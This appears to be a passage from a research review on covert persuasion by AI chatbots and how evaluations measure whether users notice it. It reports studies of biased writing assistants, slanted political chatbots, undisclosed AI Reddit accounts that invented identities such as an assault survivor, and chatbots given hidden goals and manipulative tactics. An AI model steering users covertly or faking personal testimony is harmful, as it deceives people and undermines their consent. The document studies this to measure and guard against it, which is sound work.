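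In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. Many had begun by searching their memories for something to say. When a suggestion appeared, they stopped searching and asked themselves the easier question of whether they agreed with it. If they did, or at least had no objection, they often kept it and added an example from their own lives.

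The participants felt in control throughout. One denied being influenced, saying "I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, because the negative suggestions "weren't wrong". A third noticed that the essay had moved away from its original neutral position but was comfortable with that, because they could always take the words back.

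This is partly reasonable, since writers are supposed to change an essay when they meet a good point, and these writers could delete anything. But they chose only among the ideas they were shown. A writer with the critical assistant could reject its sentence about addiction, but the assistant was much less likely to offer her one about keeping in touch with friends abroad.

The logs from the 2023 experiment are consistent with this. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions and found that people wrote more about the topics their assistant kept suggesting, and covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote unaided. Yet the typical person with an assistant took only 28 words of a 112-word essay from it. Someone who typed three quarters of an essay can reasonably claim to have written it, which makes it easy to overlook the assistant's influence on the choice of topics.

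A few people did notice the bias. One said the assistant's suggestions seemed "skewed in its agenda" and set out to rebut them, but the suggestions still influenced what the essay was about.

### Politically biased chatbots

In a conversation, users can at least see which words are the AI's. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. They randomly assigned each participant a version with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant, and did not tell participants that the chatbot might be biased.

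In one task, people gave their opinions on two obscure political topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One was a topic that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other was one that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife protection law from 1900. In the second task, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, and could revise their budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

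The chatbots' slant shifted opinions in both parties, even among people whose politics it opposed. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Opinions on the obscure topics also shifted, though less consistently. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the liberal one lowered both parties' support for the conservative topics but didn't raise support for the liberal ones.

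On the liberal topics, the neutral chatbot had already moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, so the slanted one had little further effect. Perhaps a plain description of a wildlife law makes most people like it. Whatever the reason, a chatbot with no political instructions changed people's opinions, and it is not obvious what participants should have noticed.

At the end, the researchers asked whether the chatbot was biased. In both parties, 54 percent of the people who had talked to a slanted chatbot answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". People choosing at random among those answers and the two counted as wrong, "likely no" and "definitely no", would have said yes half the time, so the result is not as much better than the autocomplete results as it looks. The 54 percent also means little without the share who said the same of the neutral chatbot, which Fisher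 and colleagues left out of their analysis of detection. People also didn't have to say which way the chatbot leaned for their answer to count as correct.

The slant was probably hard to see because it lay in the choice of emphasis. The three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, but the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Both are legitimate concerns for a mayor, so a participant would have had to think of what the chatbot was leaving out to see the bias.

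Fisher and colleagues found no significant evidence that people who recognised the bias were less affected by it. They treat this result cautiously because the sample was small and people weren't randomly assigned to recognise the bias. They are more hopeful that knowledge of AI might reduce the effect. Among Democrats discussing the conservative topics, those who said they knew more about AI than most people moved in a more liberal direction (p = 0.01), and two of the budget results weakly suggested the same pattern.

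The evidence that knowing about AI protects people from a chatbot's slant is thin. The researchers describe adding this knowledge to their model as a control variable, which tests whether knowledgeable people's opinions moved differently overall, but not whether the slant moved them less. A shift in the liberal direction would be resistance to the conservative chatbot but compliance with the liberal one. A better test would be to teach some participants about AI and not others.

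### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Participants in all these experiments knew they were using an AI system. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team hid this too. It ran more than 30 AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released.

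For each post, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model picked the best, and the account posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. The accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the comments claimed an identity in the first person.

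No one knows how many users noticed. The researchers couldn't ask them without revealing the experiment, and readers who privately suspected a bot left no record of it. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers contacted them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and they told the forum on 26 April. This suggests that nobody's suspicions led to the accounts being exposed during the four-month experiment, but it doesn't show whether any individual reader was suspicious.

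The case is also odd for a study of persuasive intent, because everybody on r/changemyview knows that replies are meant to change their mind. The accounts instead hid who was arguing and whether the experiences they described had happened. The forum's measure of success is the "delta", which users award to a comment that has changed their view, so it misses any change they don't notice.

The team's draft apparently claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, a figure repeated in the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The figure deserves little weight because the draft has been withdrawn, and the released comments don't show which model or version of the experiment produced each one, so outsiders can't redo the comparison. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't separate the effect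 of the arguments from the effect of invented testimony. A false claim to be a rape survivor might well persuade readers who would not be persuaded by the same argument if it were honestly labelled.

The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Users hadn't consented to take part or to have a model guess their ethnicity. The researchers read each comment before posting it to keep out harmful content, as Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, but this didn't address the lack of consent or the false identities. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It later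 told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A newer field experiment shows that researchers can study covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use with people's consent. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. The voters knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, but not on what subject. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For 1,422 people, the chatbot began to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation.

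After eight weeks, covert persuasion had an effect on opinion of 0.034 standard deviations. A single open attempt to persuade another group, made in a chat at the end, had an effect of 0.36. The covert attempt had few chances to work, because the AI brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Of the people assigned to the covert version, 40 percent never saw the subject mentioned.

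Users still noticed something. They rated the statements "I felt like [our platform] was trying to persuade me" and "[Our platform] felt biased" on a five-point scale. People with the unmodified chatbot did too, which gives a comparison that the writing experiments lacked. The covert instruction raised the average rating by 0.13 points for the first statement and 0.12 for the second, and both increases were only just statistically significant. They are equivalent to about one person in eight moving up a point, or about one in four if the whole difference came from the roughly half of the group who ever saw an argument for the assigned side.

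The open attempt was far more noticeable and far more effective than the covert one. It raised the sense of being persuaded by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the covert attempt. Both attempts raised suspicion about four times as much as they shifted opinion, although a standard deviation of suspicion isn't equivalent to one of opinion. Averages also don't show whether the people who became suspicious were the ones who changed their minds. Still, unlike the autocomplete results, these show no sign of a large influence that users failed to notice.

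The subject of the conversation may explain some of that contrast. Suggestions about fracking don't seem out of place to someone writing an essay about fracking, but someone planning a household budget may wonder why her chatbot has brought up basic income. Velez and colleagues mention an extreme case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

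An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot for about a week. The chatbot secretly argued for the benefits of social media with half of them and gave the other half a balanced account. In this test, where the subject was sure to come up, covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to what Jakesch and colleagues found with autocomplete. The shift was 0.10 three weeks later and a statistically insignificant 0.03 about nine weeks after the instruction ended.

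## How should an evaluation measure whether users noticed?

Suppose the woman in the online bookshop left thinking the chatbot was rather keen on the first book. If a researcher asks what she thought of the service, she says it was quick and helpful. If he asks whether it was biased, she says no, because to her bias means something worse than enthusiasm. If he asks whether it was trying to sell her a particular book, she says yes and names the right one. Her experience is the same each time, but a researcher who asked only one of the first two questions would count her among the people who didn't notice.

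To interpret a finding that most users didn't notice, a reader needs to know what the researchers asked, when they asked it, and how many users would have given the same answer after a conversation with no steering.

### What each instrument misses

| Instrument | What it records | Who it misses | Who it wrongly counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Steering that people mention unprompted | People who noticed but didn't think it worth mentioning | Hardly anyone, if the coding is strict |
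| Funnelled debriefing | The step at which people first mention steering | People who hide their suspicions | People who become suspicious during the questions |
| Yes-or-no question | Whether people accept the researcher's description | People who would use a different word for what they noticed | People who would say yes about any chatbot |
| Persuasion-knowledge scale | How strongly people agree with statements about persuasion | People with mild suspicions, if the cut-off is high | People who know a lot about advertising but missed this case |
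| Naming the promoted item | Whether people can locate the steering | People who sensed a slant but can't place it | Lucky guessers |
| Eye tracking | Where people look, and for how long | People who recognise steering from the drift of the whole reply | People who look at a label without taking it in |

Funnelled debriefing is a series of questions that starts broad and gets narrower. The researcher might begin by asking what the study was about, then whether anything about the replies seemed odd, then whether the chatbot preferred some books, then whether somebody wanted it to, and finally which book it was pushing. Participants can't go back and change an earlier answer. Each step gives a separate rate, perhaps 5 percent at the first and 40 percent at the last, and readers can decide which one matches their idea of noticing. However, participants have read the earlier questions by the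 time they reach the last one, so it will produce more suspicion than it would on its own. Some participants also hide their suspicions because they don't want to spoil the study or lose their payment.

Of the two kinds of persuasion-knowledge scale, only situational scales measure noticing. Users answer questions about a particular encounter, as when Velez and colleagues had them rate whether the platform had been trying to persuade them. Dispositional scales measure what people know in general, for instance through how far they agree that brands appear in blogs to sell products. A marketing lecturer would score highly on a dispositional scale and could still miss the promoted book. Some scales also include items on scepticism or on whether sponsorship is acceptable. Researchers should analyse those items separately, since a user can recognise steering and not mind it.

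Experts classify the same question differently. In their meta-analysis of sponsorship labels, Eisend and colleagues counted judgments of bias as a measure of credibility, separate from persuasion knowledge. By that classification, the question Salvi and colleagues asked eBook shoppers ("Did you notice any bias") measures how much people trusted the assistant, not whether they understood its purpose.

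Asking people to name the promoted item guards against vague accusations, but the researcher has to know how often a guesser would be right. With one sponsored book in every five, random guesses would be right 20 percent of the time. Guessers in the eBook experiments may have done better than that because the sponsored book came first in the list, and a shopper who assumes that shops put paid items at the top could mark it without reading the descriptions. In the group whose chatbot only placed the sponsored book first, 38 percent of the books marked by people who reported bias were sponsored (95 percent confidence interval, 23 to 52 percent). Some of these people may have noticed the placement, and others may have guessed from their experience of other shops. In political experiments, the equivalent is to ask which side the chatbot took, and a guesser would be right half the time.

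Eye tracking avoids the problem of wording, but it needs a specific spot on the screen to track, such as a label or a separate advertisement. A reply that is slanted throughout has no such spot, and a long look at a glowing description may mean suspicion or just interest.

### When the question plants the suspicion

People who are asked about steering learn that it's a possibility and search their memories for signs of it. They will usually find some, because any set of recommendations favours something. People can also remember things that weren't there. In an experiment on AI labels by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 29.5 percent of the people who had seen no label said they remembered one.

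The order of the questions matters for the same reason. Salvi and colleagues asked chat users eleven other questions about their experience before the one about bias, so they didn't raise the idea early. But they asked their two open questions, about what to improve and any other comments, after it. Asking those first would have shown who mentions promotion unprompted. Because they came later, users who mentioned promotion might only have been repeating an idea from the survey.

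It is better to ask participants whether they noticed persuasion after they make their choice, because asking earlier can change the choice. To catch suspicion as it arises, researchers could question a random subset of participants mid-conversation and estimate the persuasion effect only from the others.

### Four criteria for a test of awareness

Psychologists have had a similar argument for decades about whether influences people are unaware of affect their decisions. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks reviewed several large bodies of this research and found little convincing evidence of such influences, partly because many experiments had used poor tests of awareness. The review set out four criteria for a good test of awareness.

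Under the reliability criterion, a user's answer about whether they noticed persuasion should be affected only by things that also affect their behaviour. Answers that fail this test usually do so because people want to please the researcher or look good. A shopper who has just said in a survey that she is satisfied with her book may not want to add that an AI talked her into it. Paying for correct answers, as Werner and colleagues did in the two-novel experiment, gives people a reason to admit it.

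A question is relevant if it asks about the information that drove the behaviour. Newell and Shanks illustrate this with an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose between identical products, such as four pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the one on the far right, but said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that position had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that people lack insight into their own minds. Newell and Shanks disagree, arguing that if people look from left to right and prefer each pair that seems no worse than the one before, they end up with the last pair and are correct to say they were judging quality.

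The bookshop customer who says she chose the book because it sounded perfect for a long flight is also telling the truth. She was conscious of the praise that persuaded her, but she didn't know why the chatbot had praised that book. A low noticing rate can therefore be evidence of covert influence without being evidence of unconscious influence, and a chatbot experiment doesn't need to settle the older argument about unconscious influence. An evaluation could ask her whether she thought anyone wanted her to pick a particular book, but it would be unfair to expect her to guess the shop's exact instructions.

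Under Newell and Shanks's immediacy criterion, researchers should question people during the behaviour, if that doesn't alter it, or as soon as possible afterwards. A delay gives people time to forget a passing suspicion or to develop one, and the latter is harder to correct for.

Under the fourth criterion, sensitivity, people should answer in the best conditions for remembering, ideally while seeing the same cues that shaped their behaviour. For a chatbot, that means showing them the conversation again rather than just a list of titles, because the slant is in the descriptions.

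This last criterion creates a difficulty because a user who rereads a transcript with the question in mind will find things she missed while she was choosing. She is in the same position as the unoccupied observers in Campbell and Kirmani's salesperson experiments. Her answer shows whether she could have noticed the steering, which is useful to know, but real customers don't get a second reading with a hint. Newell and Shanks mainly want to avoid underestimating awareness, but overestimating it matters just as much for consumer protection. An evaluation should therefore measure noticing both during the conversation and after rereading, and treat the rate after rereading as an upper limit on the rate at the time.

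In a comment on the review, Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that such studies are only as compelling as their measures of awareness, and that researchers often use measures that lack these qualities. Researchers studying AI persuasion face the same temptation, since a careless question about awareness will make almost any chatbot's persuasion seem harder to notice than it is.

### Separating noticing from general suspicion

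Signal detection theory can distinguish people who notice when a chatbot is steering them from people who are suspicious of everything. It assumes that every conversation leaves a user with some suspicion, that the amount varies from person to person even when the chatbot is neutral, and that steering raises the average. Each user says "yes, it was biased" if her suspicion exceeds her own threshold.

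The hit rate is the share of people who say yes after real steering. The measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), compares it with the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50 percent, about −1 for 16 percent and about +1 for 84 percent. A d′ of 0 means steering makes people no more likely to say yes, and a d′ of 1 means steering raises suspicion by one standard deviation.

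In the eBook experiments, the closest thing to a neutral comparison is the group whose chatbot only placed the sponsored book first. The paper's supplement reports that 10.7 percent of this group reported bias. The main text doesn't give this rate, but dividing the group's detection score (3.6 percent) by the accuracy of those who reported bias (37.6 percent) gives an estimate of about 9.6 percent. Using that estimate, d′ is 0.54 for open persuasion and 0.25 for concealed persuasion. The estimate differs from the supplement's figure because the published averages give each of the five AI models equal weight, although different numbers of people reported bias with each.

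With the correct figure, the results are:

| Group | Reported bias | z | d′ compared with placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored book first | 10.7% | −1.24 | (baseline) |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | −0.76 | 0.48 |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | −1.05 | 0.19 |

Both d′ values are low. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, someone with the d′ of 0.48 found for open persuasion who saw one persuasive and one non-persuasive conversation would pick out the persuasive one about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. With the d′ of 0.19 found for concealed persuasion, they would be right about 55 percent of the time. The estimates are also imprecise, with approximate 95 percent intervals of 0.27 to 0.69 for open persuasion and −0.03 to 0.41 for concealed persuasion.

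The second interval includes zero, which is consistent with the supplement's test of the difference between 14.6 and 10.7 percent (p = 0.43 after correction for multiple comparisons). But the study was too small to conclude from this that users couldn't detect concealed persuasion. Salvi and colleagues chose their group size of 400 to detect a ten-point difference in purchases. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a four-point difference in reports of bias, they would have needed about 1,100 people in each group.

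Psychologists have often made that mistake. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on a visual learning task, none of which had found a significant sign that participants were aware of what they had learned. Pooling the results revealed a small but clear degree of awareness (0.16 standard deviations). The average experiment had about a one in five chance of detecting it.

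The baseline is also a problem because the placement chatbot promoted the sponsored books by putting them first. Some of the 10.7 percent may therefore have been correct, so the experiment has no clean false alarm rate. If the true rate were 8 percent, for example, d′ would rise to 0.64 for open persuasion and 0.35 for concealed persuasion. The d′ values in the table are best read as measuring how much more noticeable the persuasive text was than placement alone.

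In the group that received a warning and labels, 39.9 percent reported bias. The same calculation gives a d′ of 0.99 for this group, apparently twice the sensitivity, but some of the apparent improvement may be a lower threshold for reporting bias. A warning that the chatbot will promote products could lead people to report bias in any chatbot, and no group received the warning with a neutral one.

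Thresholds can greatly change a noticing rate. If the eBook shoppers had been readier to say "bias", so that 40 percent of the placement group said it, the same d′ of 0.48 would have produced a noticing rate of 59 percent in the persuasion group. That is close to the 61 percent that Werner and colleagues found with ReadMentorAI. Their experiment had no neutral group, so their customers could in principle have been no better at detecting steering than the eBook shoppers, only more willing to claim it.

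In practice that seems unlikely, because 96 percent of the people who said yes also named the right novel, which implies that only about 8 percent of them were guessing. This is a good reason to ask people to identify what the chatbot promoted, especially when an experiment has no neutral group.

### Taking apart the detection score

Salvi and colleagues' detection score combines the two kinds of evidence, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. A group's average score is therefore roughly its reporting rate multiplied by the accuracy of those who reported bias. For the persuasion group, that is 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179.

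Very different situations can produce the same score. If 90 percent of shoppers had reported bias but marked books at random because they didn't know which ones the chatbot was promoting, one in five of their marks would have been right, for a score of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The actual participants got the same score, but most of them reported nothing and the rest were usually right.

Scores of zero are another difficulty, because only people who said yes to the question about bias saw the list of books. A shopper who found the chatbot "pushy" and could have pointed to the book it was pushing would have scored zero if she didn't call that bias. The score also ignores sponsored books that people failed to mark, so someone whose searches turned up four of them could mark one and score 100 percent.

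The average score also differs from the share of people who identified a promoted product. The concealed group scored 9.5 percent, but people who marked one sponsored book and one ordinary book count as half, so the share who correctly marked at least one sponsored book could be anywhere from 9.5 to 14.6 percent. The paper, however, reads the score as meaning that fewer than one in ten people could identify the promoted products.

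The score's advantage is that every participant has one, so researchers can compare whole groups instead of only the people who reported bias. On that comparison, concealed persuasion scored significantly higher than placement (p = 0.004), although the yes-or-no rates didn't differ significantly. Because the people who reported bias were right 68 percent of the time and only about 41 percent of the group chose a sponsored book, they weren't just marking the books they had chosen. Salvi and colleagues publish both components in their supplement, which makes this check possible.

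### Sorting people by whether they noticed

No question perfectly separates users who noticed steering from those who didn't. Looking at the choices of everyone who said they didn't notice it is therefore an unreliable way to test whether steering works on people who don't notice it.

Suppose 1,000 people talk to a steering chatbot and 60 percent of them notice. Suppose also that the question correctly classifies 80 percent of those who noticed and 80 percent of those who didn't. The "unaware" group would then contain 320 of the 400 people who didn't notice, plus 120 of the 600 who did. That makes 440 people, 27 percent of whom had noticed.

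Suppose that steering changes the choices of 30 percent of those who noticed and nobody else, perhaps because only attentive users take in the arguments. The "unaware" group will contain 36 people whom the chatbot influenced, about 8 percent of the group, so a researcher would report covert influence where there was none. The error can also understate a real difference. If steering changes the choices of 40 percent of people who don't notice and 10 percent of those who do, the same sorting gives about 32 percent for the "unaware" group and 14 percent for the "aware" group, which makes noticing look much less protective than it is.

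Shanks explains the general problem as regression to the mean. Any test of awareness contains some error, so many of the people with the lowest scores were unlucky on the test and are more aware than their scores indicate. He simulated 200 people with an awareness score and a performance score that were only moderately related (r = 0.28). Those who scored zero or below on awareness still averaged 64 on performance, compared with 101 for the whole sample. Selecting people on an imperfect measure is enough to produce this result, even though it looks like unconscious processing.

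Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021) used simulations in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* to argue that Shanks's approach overestimates the artefact. *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them. The dispute is about the size of the distortion and how to correct for it, so it provides little support for making no correction.

Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose counting people as unaware only when there is positive evidence that they lack the knowledge, which they assess with Bayes factors (a measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another). This is sensible, but a single yes-or-no answer can't provide such evidence about anyone, so each participant would have to judge many conversations, some steered and some not. Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer object to sorting by awareness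 at all. They use signal detection theory to show that discarding the trials on which people report seeing something clearly can leave trials on which they are still quite able to detect it. This is a real concern for the eBook shoppers, who had a high threshold for saying "bias", because a "no" from a cautious person is weak evidence that she saw nothing.

In the two-novel experiment, the favoured book's advantage was, if anything, larger among people who said no. If the chatbot had influenced only the people who noticed, the advantage should have been larger among those who said yes, even with some people misclassified. So Werner and colleagues' result probably does include some influence on people who hadn't noticed, though their question can't measure how much.

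### A specification for measuring noticing

An evaluation that avoids these problems would follow these rules:

1. Include a neutral group with the same chatbot, the same products or topics in the same or random order, and no instruction to favour any of them. If some users receive a warning, give it to some users of the neutral chatbot as well.
2. Start the questions straight after the choice. Begin with an open question, then ask whether the chatbot favoured anything, then whether somebody wanted it to. Don't let people revise earlier answers.
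3. Ask everyone which item or side the chatbot favoured, including people who said it favoured none, and how sure they are. Compare their accuracy with the neutral group's answers instead of assuming a chance rate.
4. Show a random subset their own transcript and ask again, to estimate how noticeable the steering was on a second look.
5. Publish the exact wording, the order of the questions and the rate at each step for every group, along with d′ and its confidence interval. Report a combined score only beside its components.
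6. Choose the sample size for the noticing question as well as for purchases or attitudes, and describe a non-significant difference as inconclusive unless the interval rules out any difference large enough to matter.

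## Which experiments can detect influence that users do not report?

A randomised comparison can reveal influence that shoppers don't know about, which better survey questions can't do. Researchers randomly assign some shoppers to a chatbot that steers them and others to one that doesn't. Any difference between the groups' choices that is too large to be chance is an effect of the steering, even if every shopper insists that she made up her own mind.

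Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, set this out formally. Y(1) is 1 if a person would take the promoted action after the persuasion, and Y(0) is 1 if she would take it without any. Researchers only ever observe one of the two. The persuasion rate is the share of people who would act after persuasion among those who otherwise wouldn't:

θ = P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0)

If persuasion never discourages anyone from taking the action, θ is the difference between the two groups in the share who took it, divided by the share of the control group who didn't. In the eBook experiments, 26.8 percent of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only listed it first, and 61.2 percent did when it promoted the book openly. That gives 34.4 / 73.2, or 47 percent, so open promotion persuaded nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book.

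Some people react against a hard sell, and in that case 47 percent is a minimum, because the chatbot must have persuaded one extra person for each person it put off. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) gives the full range of possible values when researchers can't rule out such reactions.

### Four designs

The most direct design uses a neutral control group, but what the comparison measures depends on what that group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic, so the difference between the groups includes everything a persuasive conversation adds, even plain information about the issue. To isolate the effect of slant, the control chatbot has to discuss the same subject without favouring a side. Researchers also have to check that it is neutral, since the supposedly neutral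 chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' political experiment also shifted opinions.

A control arm also helps when many people in the treatment group never receive the treatment. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot argued its assigned side on basic income at least once with 44.4 percent of the covert group and 0.9 percent of the control group. The effect of 0.034 standard deviations averages over everyone assigned to the covert version. Dividing it by the 43.5-point difference in exposure gives about 0.08 for people who heard the argument because of their assignment, assuming the assignment affected opinions in no other way. Comparing people who heard the argument with people who didn't would be less reliable, because heavy users gave the chatbot more chances to make it and may differ from light users in other ways.

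Researchers can instead steer two groups toward different options, as Werner and colleagues did with two Murakami novels. If the two pushes are equally strong, the difference between the groups is twice the effect of one push, so detecting it takes only about a quarter as many participants as comparing one steered group with a neutral group. But a neutral group might not fall halfway between the two, because the chatbot may have been much better at promoting one novel than the other. The design measures how much power an operator has over the choice, but not how far either group moved from what it would have chosen without steering.

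Researchers who promote randomly chosen items don't need a control group, because they can compare users' choices with a known chance rate, such as the 20 percent in the eBook experiments by Salvi and colleagues. Each item's promoted status must be random and stay fixed, which the researchers ensured by never showing the same book twice in a session. The chance rate wouldn't work in an ordinary shop, because sponsors choose what to promote and may pick books that would have sold well anyway. Comparing choices with the chance rate also doesn't separate the effect of a book's position from the effect of what the chatbot says about it.

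Offering the choice again after disclosure tests whether people stand by their choice once they know about the steering, not whether the steering influenced it. A shopper may have been swayed and still be pleased with the book. Some people also change their minds whenever they get a second chance, so this design needs a control group as well.

In the eBook debriefing, the share of people keeping their book fell by only 2.0 points more after open persuasion than after mere placement, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −1 to 5, so responses to the second offer didn't clearly differ between the two. The only alternative to keeping the book was a dollar, so a participant who realised she would have preferred another book on the list couldn't switch to it. Letting people choose again from the same books, this time with neutral descriptions, would have been more informative.

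In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants describe what they think the AI was trying to achieve before they learn about its hidden incentive, so the disclosure cannot affect the measure of what they noticed. After the disclosure, they rate the AI's advice again. However, they are also told that the researchers had prompted the AI to use manipulative tactics, which might make them mark down good advice out of annoyance. Telling some participants only about the incentive would separate their reaction to it from their reaction to the tactics.

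### How many people were swayed without noticing?

None of these designs identifies which individuals a chatbot swayed. Some people who chose a sponsored book would have chosen it anyway, and their records look the same as those of people who were swayed. Researchers can't count the people who were both swayed and unaware, but they can calculate the minimum number.

Suppose a chatbot sways 39 of 100 shoppers, and 22 of the 100 report bias. Even if all 22 are among the 39, that leaves 17 people who were swayed and reported nothing. In general:

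share swayed and unaware ≥ persuasion effect − noticing rate

In the eBook experiments, open persuasion had an effect of 38.8 points compared with the search page, and 22.3 percent of that group reported bias. So at least 38.8 − 22.3 = 16.5 percent of the group were swayed without reporting it. Concealed persuasion had an effect of 18.3 points, and 14.6 percent of that group reported bias, so the minimum is 18.3 − 14.6 = 3.7 percent.

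These minimums depend on what the persuasive chatbot is compared with. A search page has an entirely different interface, so the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first is a better control for measuring the effect of the persuasive wording. The table also includes a comparison with the 20 percent chance rate, and gives approximate 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | What the effect includes | Minimum, open persuasion | Minimum, concealed persuasion |
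|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Switching to a chat, and the persuasive wording | 16.5% (9 to 24) | 3.7% (−3 to 11) |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | The persuasive wording alone | 12.1% (4 to 20) | −0.8% (−8 to 7) |
| 20% chance rate | All promotion, including the book's position | 18.9% (13 to 25) | 6.1% (0 to 12) |

For open persuasion, all three comparisons imply that the chatbot swayed some people who didn't report bias. For concealed persuasion, the best comparison gives a negative number, which means only that the calculation can't rule out zero. If being swayed were unrelated to reporting bias, about 12 percent of the concealed group would have been swayed without reporting bias (13.8 × 0.854), but nobody has tested that assumption.

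The intervals also assume that, within each group, people who reported bias were as likely as the rest to choose a sponsored book. If none of them chose one, the interval for open persuasion in the middle row would widen to about 3 to 21 percent, still above zero.

The minimum holds even if persuasion works in both directions, for the same reason that the 47 percent persuasion rate was a minimum. It does depend on the groups being comparable, but the concealed persuasion group took part in a later round than the groups in the first column of comparisons.

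The weakest assumption is that people who said "no" were unaware. If about one in six of them noticed the sales pitch but didn't call it bias, which is plausible, the 12.1 percent figure would fall to zero. False alarms make the figure too low, because the calculation counts them as noticing.

Anyone with the individual records could raise the minimum by subtracting only the people who both reported bias and chose a sponsored book. If half of those who reported bias had chosen a sponsored book, the figure for open persuasion would rise from 12.1 to about 23 percent. Researchers should therefore publish how many participants did both. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a test of tools that alert users to manipulation, collects suitable data by recording whether each participant flags a suspicious message and then whether they make the choice the AI was pushing.

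The method can't show that anyone was influenced without noticing in the two-novel experiment, where 61 percent of people reported an attempt to influence them and each push changed only about 18 percent of choices. Many of the people swayed may still have been unaware, but these totals are also consistent with all of them having noticed.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The broadest human test of AI manipulation so far carefully measured influence but not whether participants noticed it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran on its Gemini 3 Pro model. They involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health in each country.

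Participants first rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then discussed the topic with a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). Another third talked to a chatbot that had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to invent information or deceive anyone ("non-explicit steering"). The conversations lasted at least five turns. The control group read information cards instead.

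Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, worth $3 in the United States, to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a real bonus on their plan. In health, they compared two food supplements and could trade some of their bonus for a trial supply.

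The researchers counted an opinion as reversed if someone who began on the side opposite the promoted one crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the promoted side moved at least halfway to that end. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
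| Policy: reversed opinion | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened opinion | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched main fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

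The chatbot had its largest effects in finance. In the policy experiments, it changed opinions and raised petition signing from 34 percent to about 40 percent, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. In health, explicit steering made people switch supplements more often than the cards did. Non-explicit steering did slightly worse than the cards at strengthening preferences, and neither kind of steering clearly affected spending.

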